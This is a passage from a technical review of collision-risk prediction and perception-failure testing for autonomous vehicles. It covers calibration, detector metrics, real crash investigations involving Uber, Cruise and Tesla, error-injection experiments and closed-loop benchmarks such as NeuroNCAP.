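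RiskMonitor-T, which uses only tokens, reached 0.85 on VAD, while a network in the audit that used the 32 most confident road-user tokens reached 0.70 on the one-metre label. RiskMonitor-T received 100 tokens, and the labels and training also differed, but nobody has shown which of these differences explains the gap.

A direct test would use the same planner, label and split by scene throughout, and add the inputs in three steps: first speed, command and path, then the forecast paths of other road users, and finally the planner's internal tokens. If the internal tokens did not improve the predictions, engineers could build the monitor without access to the planner's internals, and retraining the planner would be less likely to break the monitor.

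### Treating a score as a probability

If a car brakes whenever its predicted risk passes a set threshold, its scores need to match real frequencies. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the moments it scores at 0.3 turn out to be dangerous. AUROC and AP depend only on the order of the scores, so they do not measure calibration. To calculate the expected calibration error, an engineer groups moments by score, finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of moments that were dangerous, and averages the absolute gaps, weighting each group by its size.

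*CoSel* (2026) reports a test of this kind for a planner in simulated towns. Paths with a predicted risk of 0.35 led to contact 24% of the time, compared with 46% at 0.65 and 57% at 0.75. The planner's risk limit of 0.3 therefore allowed a real risk of only about 0.2, an error on the cautious side. But when the planner used only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the paths with a predicted risk of zero also hit somebody. Adding detections from roadside sensors cut this to 2.9%. The average error of 0.074 does not separate overestimated risks from missed collisions, which are much worse because no threshold can catch a collision with a predicted risk of zero.

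Planners that limit the probability of collision are often overly cautious. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) reports that several studies found far fewer collisions than the limit allowed, and that too much caution can leave a robot unable to move. It also describes a more dangerous effect called probability dilution. If a planner becomes less sure where a pedestrian is, it spreads the probability over a wider area, so less of it falls in the car's path and the calculated risk can drop below the limit.

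A risk score can rank moments well and still be badly calibrated. *TRACE* (2026) describes a robot that follows a moving target and intervenes when its risk score reaches 0.868. The real chance of a collision at that score is about 11%. Training labelled every moment of a run that ended in a collision as dangerous, however early, which probably inflated the scores. Isotonic regression maps raw scores to observed collision frequencies with a curve that never falls. When fitted to one run, it reduced the calibration error about 200-fold on four others.

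Calibration needs checking again whenever the model or the driving changes. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* found that removing parts of a network to make it faster worsened its calibration before its ranking. A change in how common danger is matters even more. If a 50% prediction is correctly calibrated on recordings where 8% of moments are dangerous, the same prediction corresponds to a probability of about 0.1% where one moment in 10,000 is dangerous.

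### Scoring the detector behind the predictor

Most predictors depend on a detector, and engineers usually choose the detector by its mean average precision (mAP), the AP of its boxes averaged over object classes, or by the nuScenes Detection Score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that these scores treat all errors alike, so missing a car parked beyond a junction lowers them as much as missing one stopped in the lane ahead. The paper proposes scoring each error by the effort needed to avoid the collision it could cause.

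An older approach uses a planner to decide which errors matter. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced PKL, which runs a trained planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the two sets of likely paths differ. In a simplified case with two possible paths, the planner gives braking 80% and continuing 20% when it has the true objects:

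PKL = 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ chance of braking with detected objects) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ chance of continuing with detected objects)

If the detector misses a pedestrian in the lane and the probability of braking drops to 10%, PKL is 1.36. If it misses a parked car behind and the probability drops only to 79%, PKL is 0.0003. Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge and found that it agreed only somewhat with mAP.

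*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) modifies average precision to count only objects that are in view and matter to the plan, and to measure error at the surface nearest the car instead of at the object's centre. For example, if a detector underestimates the length of a 12-metre lorry by 2 metres, the centre may be only 1 metre off while the rear bumper is 2 metres off.

The best direct test favours the plain scores, despite these persuasive arguments. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) compared detectors' scores on different measures with how well a car drove in closed-loop simulation using each detector. A planner-based measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the driving score and 0.77 with the number of collisions. The mAP-based measures did clearly better, and the nuScenes Detection Score was the best predictor. A likely reason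 is that a plan-weighted score depends on a few critical objects and on how one planner behaves, while a plain score averages over many more objects. The experiment used only one planner, PlanT, so another might give a different result.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) shows that the benefit of better detections can depend on the planner. Its method, R2R, improves released models' detections of other vehicles. The improved detections helped a rule-based planner complete more 16-second drives with all three detectors tested, mainly because it had fewer collisions. A learned planner improved with only two of the three. Even with perfect detections, the learned planner completed only 57% of the drives, against 90% for the rule-based one, so better detection had less chance to help it. An engineer can therefore use the plain score to choose between detectors and the plan-weighted scores to decide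 which errors to fix first, but should confirm the choice with the planner that will drive the car.

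## Finding the ways perception fails

A crash often starts with one error at a bad moment, so engineers study each kind of error separately as well as scoring the detector as a whole. They ask what causes each one, whether it raises or lowers the estimated risk, whether the car's own systems could detect it, and which test reveals it.

### Missed objects

A perception system can leave a pedestrian off its object list when the pedestrian is partly hidden behind a van, reflects only a few lidar pulses, or stands in shadow against a dark wall. A collision predictor that works from that list then underestimates the risk and gives no sign of uncertainty.

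In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 6,019 frames from nuScenes and checked for missed road users in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car and 5.5 metres to each side. The detector missed at least one in 918 frames, or 15%. Using its low confidence as a warning sign was worse than guessing at finding these frames, with an AUROC of 0.436. Frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so they are also more likely to contain at least one that scores highly. Monitors trained to spot misses do better, though not by a wide margin.

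The 15% overstates the danger, because it includes road users who were far away or barely visible, and boxes that were more than 3 metres off. An engineer can find the misses that matter by counting only those that lead to a bad plan. Xiong and colleagues did this for the four planners they used to test RiskMonitor. They counted a planned path as a collision if it came within a metre of a recorded road user, then checked whether the planner had detected that road user. Between 10.6% and 20.7% of the collisions involved a road user that the planner had not detected.

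The next table shows how many of these collisions each version of the monitor caught at a threshold where it flagged 10% of safe moments. RiskMonitor-T uses only the planner's tokens, and RiskMonitor-G also uses the forecast positions of other road users.

| Planner | Collisions with an undetected object | Caught by T: undetected | Caught by T: detected | Caught by G: undetected | Caught by G: detected |
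|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 10.6% | 12.5% | 56.9% | 17.5% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 20.7% | 42.7% | 56.7% | 75.0% | 69.8% |
| GenAD | 12.7% | 48.3% | 65.8% | 63.8% | 77.0% |
| SparseDrive | 13.0% | 51.7% | 64.5% | 77.6% | 72.9% |

The token-only monitor separated collisions from normal driving almost as well when the object was undetected (AUROC 0.82 to 0.89) as when it was detected (0.83 to 0.89). It still caught fewer of the collisions with undetected objects at this threshold, because their scores were usually above those of normal driving but less often near the top. The signal from undetected objects in the tokens is therefore often too weak for a monitor that must raise few false alarms.

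UniAD has the worst result because it passes on only the road users it tracks. The other planners probably pass on weak candidates as well, which would explain why the forecast positions helped them. UniAD's figures come from only about 40 moments. Its 10.6% share is probably too low because the test left out every moment when UniAD tracked no vehicle.

The rule for matching detections to real objects can also change the result. The released version of GenAD labels trucks, buses and trailers as cars, and Xiong and colleagues counted these as detections. If they had required the right class, the share of GenAD's collisions that involved an undetected object would have been 32.4%. Even so, for all four planners, most collisions involved an object the planner had detected, so a perfect detector would not have prevented them.

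### Classes that keep changing

Many forecasting programs use an object's class to predict how it will move, for example that a car will follow its lane or that a pedestrian may walk in any direction. When the class changes, so does the forecast, and some trackers treat the reclassified object as a new one and discard its past positions. Without past positions the program can't calculate a speed, so it may forecast that the object will stay still. The estimated risk can then remain low until the object is in the autonomous vehicle's path.

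This happened in Tempe on the night of March 18, 2018, when the Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash reconstructs what the software calculated:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
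| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 110 metres away. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car had to start at least 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time, but the software did not forecast that she would enter the car's lane until 1.2 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

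Two other design choices made the crash worse. Uber had added a one-second wait before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The system also braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, and otherwise slowed gently and sounded an alert. The car therefore began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed to about 17 mph. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors.

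Unlike a missed object, an unstable class can be detected by the system, because its own software produces every change. A simple program can count the changes and raise the estimated risk when there are many. To test for this problem, engineers replay recordings, find each change of class and measure how far the forecasts made just afterwards were from what the object did. A tracker that keeps an object's past positions when its class changes avoids the worst of these errors.

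### Wrong position or speed

A knock or a change in temperature can turn a sensor slightly on its mount. If the sensor points 1 degree off, an object 50 metres away appears 0.9 metres to one side of its true position. At 2 degrees the error is 1.7 metres, about half a lane. Such errors can make a stopped car in the ego vehicle's lane appear to be outside it, or a parked car outside the lane appear to be in it, so the estimated risk can be too low or too high.

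An error in the estimated closing speed changes when the alarm sounds. Suppose a car is closing on a slower one at 10 metres per second and the system warns at a time to collision (TTC) of 3.5 seconds. The alarm should sound with 35 metres left. If the system estimates the closing speed at 7 metres per second, the alarm sounds at 24.5 metres, about a second late.

The system can detect some of these errors by comparing sensors, but not errors that all its sensors share. If a camera and a lidar place the same car a metre apart, for example, at least one of them is wrong. To test for these errors, engineers drive near a second vehicle that carries a precise positioning system and compare its recorded positions with the system's estimates. They can also deliberately shift the calibration in recorded data to find out how large an error the predictor tolerates.

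### Phantom objects

Radar echoes from a metal bridge, reflections in wet asphalt or a picture of a person on the back of a van can all make a car detect something that isn't there. The estimated risk goes up, and the car may brake needlessly with traffic close behind. These false detections also cause harm indirectly, because engineers respond to them by raising thresholds or adding delays, such as Uber's one-second wait.

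Drivers notice needless braking, but its cause is harder to establish. In July 2026 NHTSA closed an evaluation, begun in 2022, of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. That judgement about harm does not establish how often the cars braked for objects that did not exist.

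Phantom detections often last only a few frames or come from only one sensor, so a system can catch many of them by requiring a second sensor to detect the same object. But this rule discards real objects that only one sensor has detected. The right test for phantoms is many hours of uneventful driving in which someone reviews every hard braking event.

### Objects hidden from view

When a van hides a pedestrian, the sensors receive no signal from her, so the detector makes no mistake in missing her. The error comes if the predictor then treats the space behind the van as empty. A system can recognise this failure because it can calculate which areas its sensors can't reach and mark them as unknown instead of free.

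The car can then choose a speed that lets it stop if something emerges. If it needs half a second to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within 6 metres from about 23 km/h. A car that assumed someone was behind every parked van would drive so slowly that it obstructed traffic, so planners also need an estimate of how likely a person is to be there. To test this, engineers move a dummy out from behind an obstacle, or take a recording in which a pedestrian was visible early and delete her from the sensor data until a chosen moment. They then check what speed the planner had chosen by the time the dummy or pedestrian appeared.

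A collision can also hide a person. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order of that month, it then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph.

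Cruise's recall report to NHTSA in November 2023, which covered 950 vehicles, explains why the car moved again. The collision detection software classified the impact as a side impact, so the car tried to leave the traffic lane. It should have stayed where it was, because it had struck a person with its front. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the woman's legs were still visible to a side camera. The system detected them briefly but did not classify or track them.

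The collision had already happened, so the car needed an estimate of whether it was safe to start moving, which the collision predictors described so far would not have provided. The woman's disappearance from the object list should have counted as evidence that it was not safe. A person who was in front of the bumper one second ago and has not reappeared on either side is probably underneath. Engineers can test whether a car handles this case by removing a tracked pedestrian from the sensor data at the moment of contact and checking that the car stays still.

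### Degraded sensors and weather

Glare can wash out part of a camera image, fog lowers contrast, and dirt on a lens blocks the same patch of every frame. The detector then usually finds objects later, so the estimated risk stays low for too long. At 100 km/h, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 78 metres to stop. If fog cuts its detection distance to 50 metres, it hits a stationary vehicle at about 66 km/h.

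Night causes a similar loss. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, published tests of automatic emergency braking in the dark, using a pedestrian dummy in various clothes. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester hit it only once. Reflective strips, which make people easier for human drivers to see, made the Honda and the Mazda perform worse. The tests covered three driver-assistance systems, not driverless cars, but they show how much systems with the same purpose can differ.

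A US investigation of Tesla centers on whether a car can detect when its view has deteriorated. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view was poor and warn the driver. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an evaluation based initially on four reports of crashes in reduced visibility.

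NHTSA closed the evaluation on March 18, 2026, with nine crashes on record, one of them fatal, and moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an improved version of the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, that update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

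The true number of crashes may be higher. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, and FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that the agency was checking whether six more crashes were related. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. Nobody has published how many miles these cars drove in fog or glare, so the nine crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate or to compare FSD with human drivers in the same conditions.

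NHTSA (2026) opened the new stage to assess whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver in time to respond. The latest official step is a letter to Tesla of July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In it, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the time between the onset of poor visibility and the alert, and any conditions that the system can't recognise. NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, reports that Tesla had until August 12 to reply and that an engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. By early December 2026 there were no news reports of either outcome.

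The letter's questions would make a good test plan for any perception system. A score averaged over a day's driving hides the loss of range during a few minutes of dense fog, so engineers should measure detection distance separately for each level of visibility, as well as how long the system takes to recognise that its range has dropped. Additional sensors help if the system uses them well. Mustajbasic found that a network that weights camera, lidar and radar according to the situation copes better with a degraded sensor than one that merges their data in a fixed way.

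### Unfamiliar objects and road layouts

A detector trained on a fixed list of classes has no category for a sofa on the motorway or an overturned lorry. It may miss the object or assign it to the nearest class, sometimes with high confidence, so the system often can't detect the error. The system then uses the wrong class to predict how the object will move. For example, if the detector labels a horse as a car, the system will predict that the horse stays in its lane.

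The RiskMonitor tests give a rough measure of the problem. Xiong and colleagues set aside collisions with objects that the nuScenes detection test does not score, such as debris and things that people push along. These collisions made up 8.4% of VAD's planned collisions and 6.5% of SparseDrive's. Driverless cars on the road have had similar trouble, and Waymo recalled its software in 2025 after cars hit chains and gates.

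Unfamiliar road layouts cause a different error. At roadworks with temporary lanes, the system may detect all the vehicles correctly but forecast that they will follow the old lanes, through the cones. The risk estimate is then too high for some vehicles and too low for others. A mismatch between the stored map and the observed lane markings can reveal this error, as can several vehicles departing from their forecasts at the same place.

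Engineers test how a system handles unfamiliar objects by removing one class, such as motorcycles, from the training data and measuring whether the system still treats motorcycles as obstacles. Occupancy grids should do better than object lists on this test because they don't depend on a class, but this isn't guaranteed, since a network that predicts occupancy can also fail on shapes it was never trained on.

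### Misread signals and markings

A camera image of a large junction may show six traffic lights, only one of which applies to the car's lane, and the system may read the wrong one. Low sun behind the lights, a missing lamp or an old lane line showing under a new one can also cause errors. These errors can make the risk estimate wrong even when the system detects every road user. If it reads a red light as green, it will predict that cars on the crossing road will wait, and will rate driving through as safe.

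In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The agency had 58 reports, covering 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (*美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*, 2026). In six of the reports, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Some owners complained that the system had not recognised traffic lights correctly, but a planning error can also make a car run a red light that it has recognised.

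The same doubt applies to a petition that NHTSA began to evaluate in October 2026. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records an allegation that Tesla's driverless taxis break the lower speed limits in school zones. The agency lists four incidents and no crashes, and has not established a cause. The car could misread the sign, rely on an outdated map, or fail to work out whether the limit is active, since school-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while a light flashes.

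A system can sometimes notice that it has misread a traffic light by checking what other vehicles are doing, for instance when the light appears green but every car in the neighbouring lanes is standing still. Tests should count errors per junction instead of per frame, because a system that reads the light correctly in 99% of frames may still be wrong for three seconds in a row at one junction, which is long enough to cause a crash.

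### Delay

Sensor data take time to reach the computer, wait for a free processor and pass through the neural networks. By the time the planner uses an object's position, the object has moved by its speed times the delay. A car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds. The risk estimate can be too high if the object is leaving the autonomous vehicle's path, or too low if it is entering it.

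Delay is one of the easier failures for the system to detect, as long as every measurement is stamped with the time the sensor took it and all the clocks are synchronized. The software can then estimate where each object is now by projecting it forward along its path. Engineers should test the longest delays as well as the average, because delays often grow in crowded scenes, when the computer has the most objects to process and a late estimate is most dangerous.

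### Deliberate tampering

Attackers can also cause perception errors by changing how an object or sign appears to a sensor or by sending the sensor false signals. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, review research on such attacks, including ones against systems that combine several sensors. They point out that very different methods lead to similar errors: the system detects an object that isn't there, misses a real one or puts an object in the wrong place.

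Tampering affects the risk estimate in the same ways as accidental errors, but the probabilities are different. If random misses last half a second only once in a thousand hours, that rate is somewhat reassuring about accidental errors, but it doesn't apply to an attacker, who can choose the place and try repeatedly. Comparing several kinds of sensor makes tampering harder and gives the system a chance to notice it, though attacks on combined sensors show that this doesn't always work. Testers can skip the attack and insert the most harmful error at the worst moment, to check whether the rest of the system keeps the car safe.

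### Putting errors into a driving system

Engineers can insert errors at the sensor, for example by adding fog to an image, or where perception passes its results to the planner. A perception error model inserts them before the planner by taking the true positions of everything in a simulator and altering them as a real detector might, by deleting an object, moving it or delaying it. This avoids simulating sensor data, and the same set of errors can test any planner. Nascimento and colleagues note that some of these models only alter objects that exist in the scene, so they can't produce phantom objects.

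The model also has to reproduce how long errors last. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row, or half a second, starting at a given frame is 1 in 100,000. If each miss makes the next one 80% likely, the chance is about 1 in 24, although the overall miss rate is the same. Some models therefore learn the duration of errors from recorded driving.

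In the experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, a simulated car had to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five other cars came from the left at up to 54 km/h and had the right of way. The planner looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of the gap. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings with ordinary sensor noise and 9,661 in which the program could also insert one kind of error. About 1% of the ordinary crossings ended in a collision.

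The table gives the odds of a collision relative to those in the ordinary crossings. Collisions were rare, so an odds ratio of 5 means nearly five times as many collisions.

| Error | What the planner received | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | One crossing car was absent | 5.20 | 3.91–6.88 |
| Blind region | A strip 40 to 60 degrees wide was empty | 4.92 | 3.69–6.54 |
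| Wrong angle | The scene was rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.52 | 1.94–3.27 |
| Phantom object | A car that did not exist was present | 2.23 | 1.53–3.17 |
| Delay | Positions were 0.29 or 0.58 seconds old | 1.81 | 1.11–2.81 |
| Wrong distance | All distances to the junction were scaled by one random factor | 1.46 | 0.68–2.74 |

Missing information was more dangerous than wrong information, which fits the Tempe and Tesla cases. The result for phantoms is less obvious. This planner aims for the middle of a gap, so a phantom car can probably push it towards a worse gap instead of making it more careful, as might be expected.

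The effects varied widely around the average within each type of error. Rotating the scene 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating it to the left by any amount made no clear difference. Rotations of 5 degrees, which are large for a calibration error, had no clear effect in either direction. Delays of 0.29 seconds did not raise the odds, but delays of 0.58 seconds tripled them. So the ranking depends partly on the sizes of error the researchers chose. It also depends on the junction, because all the traffic came from the left.

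Errors that lasted for a whole run multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.9, and errors that came and went multiplied them by 2.3. The chance of an error mattered even more. At 5%, collisions were no more common than in ordinary crossings, but at 50% the odds were 8.5 times as high.

Nascimento and colleagues also report that inserting errors cut the average closest distance to crossing traffic from 8.62 to 7.02 metres, which they treat as a sign of hidden risk. The errors can't account for most of that drop. In half of the test conditions, the program decided once, at the start of each run, whether to insert an error, with a 1% to 50% chance of doing so. Only about 18% of those runs contained an error, yet the average distance across all of them fell by 1.73 metres. For the errors to cause that, each run with one would have had to lose about 9.5 metres, which is more than the whole distance.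 Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs.

That makes the comparison with ordinary crossings less certain for collisions too. The comparison between types of error is more reliable, because every type was tested with the same mix of probabilities and durations. An engineer using the method should repeat it with the planner that will drive the car, on several kinds of road, with error sizes and durations measured from that car's perception system. On a motorway, for example, misjudging the speed of the car ahead, which this experiment did not test separately, may well matter more than missing a car on a side road.

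## Testing collision avoidance in simulation and on the track

A car can crash even if its predictor predicts the collision in time, because the planner may not respond, brake too gently or swerve into something else. Engineers therefore test the whole system by putting it on a collision course and checking whether it avoids the crash. They also have to check that it doesn't overreact, because a car that braked hard all the time would avoid most collisions with things ahead of it but would not be practical to drive.

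### Ways to create the danger

Incidents from a company's own test fleet are the easiest test scenarios to obtain. When a test driver takes over from the software, engineers can simulate what the software would have done. But the recording only shows how other road users responded to the human driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes replacing another road user's recorded behaviour with a model of human collision avoidance if the simulated car's path overlaps that road user's recorded path. The model includes a response time and realistic limits on braking and steering. For instance, if the software would have slowed for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, the model estimates how soon the following driver would brake. Without the model, the following car would drive into the slower one, as the replayed traffic did in the AETHER tests. Replayed incidents are based on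 real events, but the further the simulated car departs from the recording, the more the result depends on the model.

In a scripted scenario, an engineer specifies what the other road users do, such as a car pulling out of a side road at 5 metres per second when the ego vehicle is 30 metres away. By changing one number at a time, the engineer can find the speed or distance at which the system begins to fail, and can repeat the same test on the next software version. However, a script contains only the dangers that someone thought of, and the images usually come from a graphics engine, so they differ from the real footage used to train a camera network.

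Neural rendering narrows that difference. NeuroNCAP uses it to produce images of a recorded scene from new positions. The technique can also add, remove or move vehicles. The images are nearly photographic, but only close to the recorded route.

Other programs generate the dangerous motion as well. Chen and colleagues trained a generator on COLLIDE, their set of synthetic crashes. The user picks a crash type and the time until impact, and the network predicts where the two vehicles will be when they collide. A path-drawing program then steers the other car there. The generated car hit the ego vehicle in 81% of cases, compared with 25% for the best of the existing methods they adapted to the task. Three rule-based planners also failed more often in these scenes than in that method's scenes. Generated scenes can prove that a weakness exists, but they don't show how often the situation comes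 up. A planner's crash count also means little unless the testers have removed scenes in which no driver could avoid a crash.

A world model generates the sensor data itself, based on what it has learned about how street scenes look and change. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February that produces both camera and lidar data and can start from a real event before continuing with generated images. According to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), it can simulate tornadoes and wandering elephants. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, cautions that even the best simulators can't predict every random hazard. A generated elephant may also move differently from a real one, so avoiding it in simulation is weak evidence that the vehicle would avoid a real elephant.

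Companies can use the same kind of model for training. In *CorrectAD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) generated videos resembling a planner's failures and retrained the planner on them, which cut collision rates by 39% on nuScenes and 27% on a company's own data. But if one generator supplies both the training and the test scenes, a planner can improve its test results by learning the generator's quirks.

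Tests on a track use the car's real sensors, brakes and tyres, so they include brake delay and wet asphalt, which simulators often leave out. Track tests have the same drawbacks as crashes staged for training, and the dummies also limit the speed. Even collecting sensor data this way takes care. Waymo's team first rehearses with only one vehicle or person moving at a time, and marks the point by which the responding car must brake and a line that the others must not cross.

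### One run in NeuroNCAP

In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) combined neural rendering with scenarios modelled on the crash-avoidance tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings. They took 14 nuScenes recordings, removed the moving road users, and put one back as a target on a collision course with the ego vehicle. The two collide after about four seconds if neither changes speed or direction. The target stands in the ego vehicle's lane, drifts into that lane from the opposite direction, or crosses from the side.

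Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 8 metres per second towards a car standing 32 metres ahead. The planner first receives some earlier images, so that it has a history of the scene. The simulation then repeats four steps, each round covering, say, half a second:

1. The renderer produces the images that the car's cameras would record from its present position, with the target in its new place.
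2. The planner takes the images, the car's speed and a command such as "go straight", and outputs a path for the next three seconds. Here it plans to slow gently.
3. A controller converts the path into an acceleration and a steering angle, here −2 metres per second squared and zero.
4. A simple model of the car's motion applies them. The car moves 4 metres and slows to 7 metres per second, so the next round starts with 28 metres left.

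If the controller had turned the wheels, the motion model would also have changed the car's heading:

change in heading = speed × tan(steering angle) ÷ wheelbase × length of the step

A car with a 2.6-metre wheelbase, travelling at 8 metres per second with a steering angle of 5 degrees, turns by about 8 degrees in half a second.

A run without a collision scores 5. Any other run scores

4 × (1 − impact speed ÷ impact speed if the car had not reacted)

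and never less than 0. If the car brakes late and hits the target at 4 metres per second instead of 8, it scores 2. Ljungbergh and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times, with small random changes to the target's position, angle and speed.

UniAD and VAD were each tested with and without UniAD's final correction step, which moves the points of the planned path away from places where the planner expects other road users to be. UniAD normally includes this step and VAD does not. Both were compared with a simple rule that uses the planner's own detections. The rule keeps the car at a constant speed unless an object is within 2 metres to either side of its path and less than two seconds ahead, in which case it brakes.

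| System | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average collision rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% | 0.73 |
| UniAD, corrected | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% | 1.84 |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% | 0.66 |
| VAD, corrected | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% | 2.75 |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% | 2.65 |
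| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% | 68.7% | 2.67 |

The results in the stationary column are the most damaging for the planners. Without correction, UniAD hit a stopped car in its own lane in 88% of runs, while a one-line rule using the same detections hit it in under 10%. UniAD had therefore detected the obstacle but still planned a path through it. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these scenes and the ordinary driving the planners were trained on. VAD was trained with penalties meant to keep its plan consistent with its own forecasts, but their effect did not carry over to these situations.

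The rule fails in every frontal run because braking can't prevent a head-on collision, and in every side run because the crossing car enters the rule's narrow corridor too late. But the rule does slow the car. Its frontal score of 1.80 means that the average impact speed was about 55% of what it would have been without a reaction, close to the 50% that a complete stop would give if both vehicles had been going equally fast. Without correction, UniAD scores 0.10 in frontal runs, and 0.08 of that comes from the 1.6% of runs in which it avoided a crash, so it barely slowed in the others.

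The correction step helps, but it takes too little account of the car's width, so some adjusted paths still clip the target. It also moves each point of the path separately, and in some runs the points moved in opposite directions, which made the car steer into the target and accelerate just before impact. When Xiong and colleagues instead let RiskMonitor's alarms trigger full braking, UniAD's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

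*VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a frontal score of 2.38 for a newer planner, VaVAM, well above VAD's 1.44. Under the scoring formula, that score still means VaVAM crashed in about 52% of the runs if every crash happened at full speed, and in more if some were slower.

These percentages are less general than they look, because the frontal and side results each come from only five recorded scenes.

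### Planning at the last possible moment

NeuroNCAP gives the planner about four seconds to react, while the two benchmarks that Goldshmidt and colleagues built for the BADAS-3.0 network leave it almost no time to spare. Both of their benchmarks are open-loop, meaning that a program checks a single plan against the hazard's fixed path. Any released planner can therefore be tested without connecting it to a simulator, and one of the benchmarks can use real video.

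The first benchmark replays 356 Euro NCAP scenarios in CARLA, with cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as hazards. In each scenario Goldshmidt and colleagues find the last-chance instant, the last moment at which braking at 6 metres per second squared still avoids the collision. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h could avoid the collision by braking at 4.2 metres per second squared if it started half a second before that instant.

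Each scenario has a twin with the hazard removed. A planner fails the twin if its braking averages more than 3.5 metres per second squared over any half-second, or if it moves more than 2.5 metres sideways. It passes the pair only if it avoids the collision in the original scene and stays within these limits in the twin.

The second benchmark, DCA-Bench, uses 100 real collisions and near-misses from Nexar's dashcam videos. Annotators reconstructed the motion of everyone involved and cut each video at the last point where the driver could have avoided the crash. The planner receives the two seconds before the cut, and the program replays its plan for four seconds. The plan fails if the car comes within 0.3 metres of another road user, strays more than 2.5 metres sideways from the recorded path, or would have to brake harder than 8.8 metres per second squared. The twin comes from earlier in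 the same video, before the hazard is visible, and 89 videos were long enough to include one.

| Planner | Euro NCAP pairs passed | DCA-Bench pairs passed | DCA-Bench twins failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-3.0, one camera | 15.4% | 39.3% | 13.5% |
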